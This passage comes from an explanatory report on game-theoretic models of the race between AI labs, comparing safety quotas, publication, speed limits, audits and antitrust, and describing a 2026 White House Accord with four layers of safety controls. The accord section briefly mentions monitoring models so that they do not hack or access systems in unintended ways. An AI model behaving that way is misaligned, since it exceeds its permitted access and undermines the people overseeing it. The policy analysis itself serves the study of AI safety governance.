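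D < μV / (λ·exp(−λτ))

Suppose deployment after two years has an even chance of being safe and the labs' values grow 50 percent a year. The labs then accept the fee only if D is less than about three times the value of one lab. If D is larger, they turn down the deal, which at least avoids speeding them up but leaves the fund with nothing.

Even if the money does flow, the chance of a safe deployment would have to reach 99.4 percent to close the range of loss-making races, given the numbers in the table above and a loser's share of 10 percent. If the loser gets nothing, the range never closes completely. When there is little safety research to begin with, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only 29 percent.

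Kapelko considers the choice of research projects the most important condition. Some alignment research also makes AI more capable. If more than a critical fraction of the funded work does this, the fund never catches up with the leading lab, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. In the stricter version of the model, any amount of such work makes a very large fund counterproductive.

### Limits on speed, safety quotas and publication

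The table uses Gan's calibrated model to compare several policies for the same race, with three labs and a full-speed risk of 75 percent. The last column gives each policy's reduction in risk as a share of the reduction from a common rule on research.

| Policy | Compute for capability research | Risk of catastrophe | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| One lab adopts the common rule alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% | 27% |
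| Every lab puts 25% of compute into safety | 75% | 53.6% | 31% |
| Prize cut by two thirds | 8.4% | 48.7% | 38% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% | 40% |
| All capability findings published at once | 0.06% | 6% | 100% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% | 100% |

The fourth row comes from a sensitivity test, not a policy proposal, but it shows what a windfall clause of that size could do.

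One lab's restraint helps less than a third as much as the same restraint by all three, even though the rivals slow down somewhat. But Gan shows that, with N labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of a lab's business. This threshold is 3 for three labs, which is exactly the ratio in the calibration. It is 8 for four labs, so at a ratio of 3 the rivals would speed up.

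The safety quota raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute. A calculation from Gan's equations suggests that the risk would fall to about 46 percent if labs kept other research at 50 percent of compute. But safer development makes speed less risky, so labs raise that share to 75 percent, the most the quota allows, which undoes about a quarter of the improvement. With the same quota and a common rule on other research, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

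If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. A lab that does more research also makes every lab arrive sooner and raises the danger of the shared frontier, so it takes the full hazard into account. This removes both causes of the race, so the labs choose the speed that a common rule would have set.

Gan calls this an ideal case. A delay before publication gives the lab a head start, and secret research brings back the incentive to race. The model also leaves out that publication helps foreign rivals and would give findings about dangerous capabilities to people who want to misuse them. Full publication is therefore more useful for showing that the race depends on being able to keep a lead than as a ready policy.

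### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to set up four layers of controls. The first is internal monitoring, including checks that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The second is an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works, the third is an independent auditor that assesses it, and the fourth is a committee of independent board members that oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

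The accord is voluntary. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accept that these controls could eventually become law.

Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of development. In the model, it doesn't slow the race because each lab still gains as much from arriving early. It could still reduce the risk by leading labs to do more safety work, but they might offset that by speeding up, and the safety quota in the table gives an idea of how much. Turning the four layers into law would add penalties but still let each lab choose its speed.

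In the baseline model with two developers and a prize of 100, a developer at the optimal level of safety would gain at a rate of 9.5 per unit of safety it gave up. Without penalties, a moral commitment would have to be worth that much to the developer to keep it at the optimal level.

Gan's model does not cover how well audits work, and audits may help more than it suggests. If safety depends on the least careful developer, each developer will match the others' precautions when it can see them. In the earlier two-developer example with a prize, making spending visible lowered the price of anarchy from 17.8 to 2.2. But the accord sends the auditors' reports to a company's own board and, as Gan notes, doesn't require publication. Sharing the results with rivals, perhaps at the regular meetings, would bring the accord closer to that example.

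### Antitrust, enforcement and foreign rivals

Under a common rule on research, competitors agree to develop their products more slowly, which is the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent. Even the accord's meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm's analysis that Gan cites. US law leaves some room, because the Justice Department weighs how qualifying research ventures and standard-setting affect competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan argues for separating standards for safety and pace from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

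That caution is justified, because the pace that is best for the labs as a group doesn't account for the effects on everyone else. The labs could agree to go too slowly, delaying AI's benefits to the public, or too fast, because the public bears most of the harm. A government limit or charge avoids the cartel and part of this problem.

Any limit on speed also has to deter cheating. When the other labs obey a common rule, a lab that secretly advances faster improves its odds of winning. Based on Gan's figures, arriving a month early would raise that lab's expected payoff by about 2.7 percent, after subtracting the extra danger to itself. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine needed to deter cheating would have to exceed 5 percent of the lab's expected payoff for each month gained. A company could conceivably be fined that much, but only under a law.

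The US government has shown little interest in such a law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves. The clause about later legislation still allows for such a law, and the audits could give a future regulator something to enforce.

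Foreign rivals are the most serious obstacle because domestic law doesn't bind them. In early October, Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

If the charge of 9.5 applies to only one of the two developers in the baseline example, that developer meets its standard and the other stops spending on safety. The risk falls from 10 to 7.1 percent and the price of anarchy from 3.5 to 2.7, which is about a third of the possible improvement. The regulated developer's chance of winning drops from 50 to 28 percent. A stricter standard could bring the risk down to the optimal 0.5 percent by making the regulated developer do all the safety work for both, but its chance of winning would then be 13 percent, which few governments would accept.

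These figures assume that one developer's safety work protects everybody. If safety instead depends on the least careful developer (the weakest-link rule), regulating one side achieves nothing unless the other side follows. Domestic rules on research that others can use are therefore worth having even without a treaty, but rules on precautions that every lab must take depend much more on foreign cooperation. *Agreements Have a Clock* similarly finds that domestic labs can slow down enough to lower the worldwide risk somewhat without losing their lead to a foreign rival.
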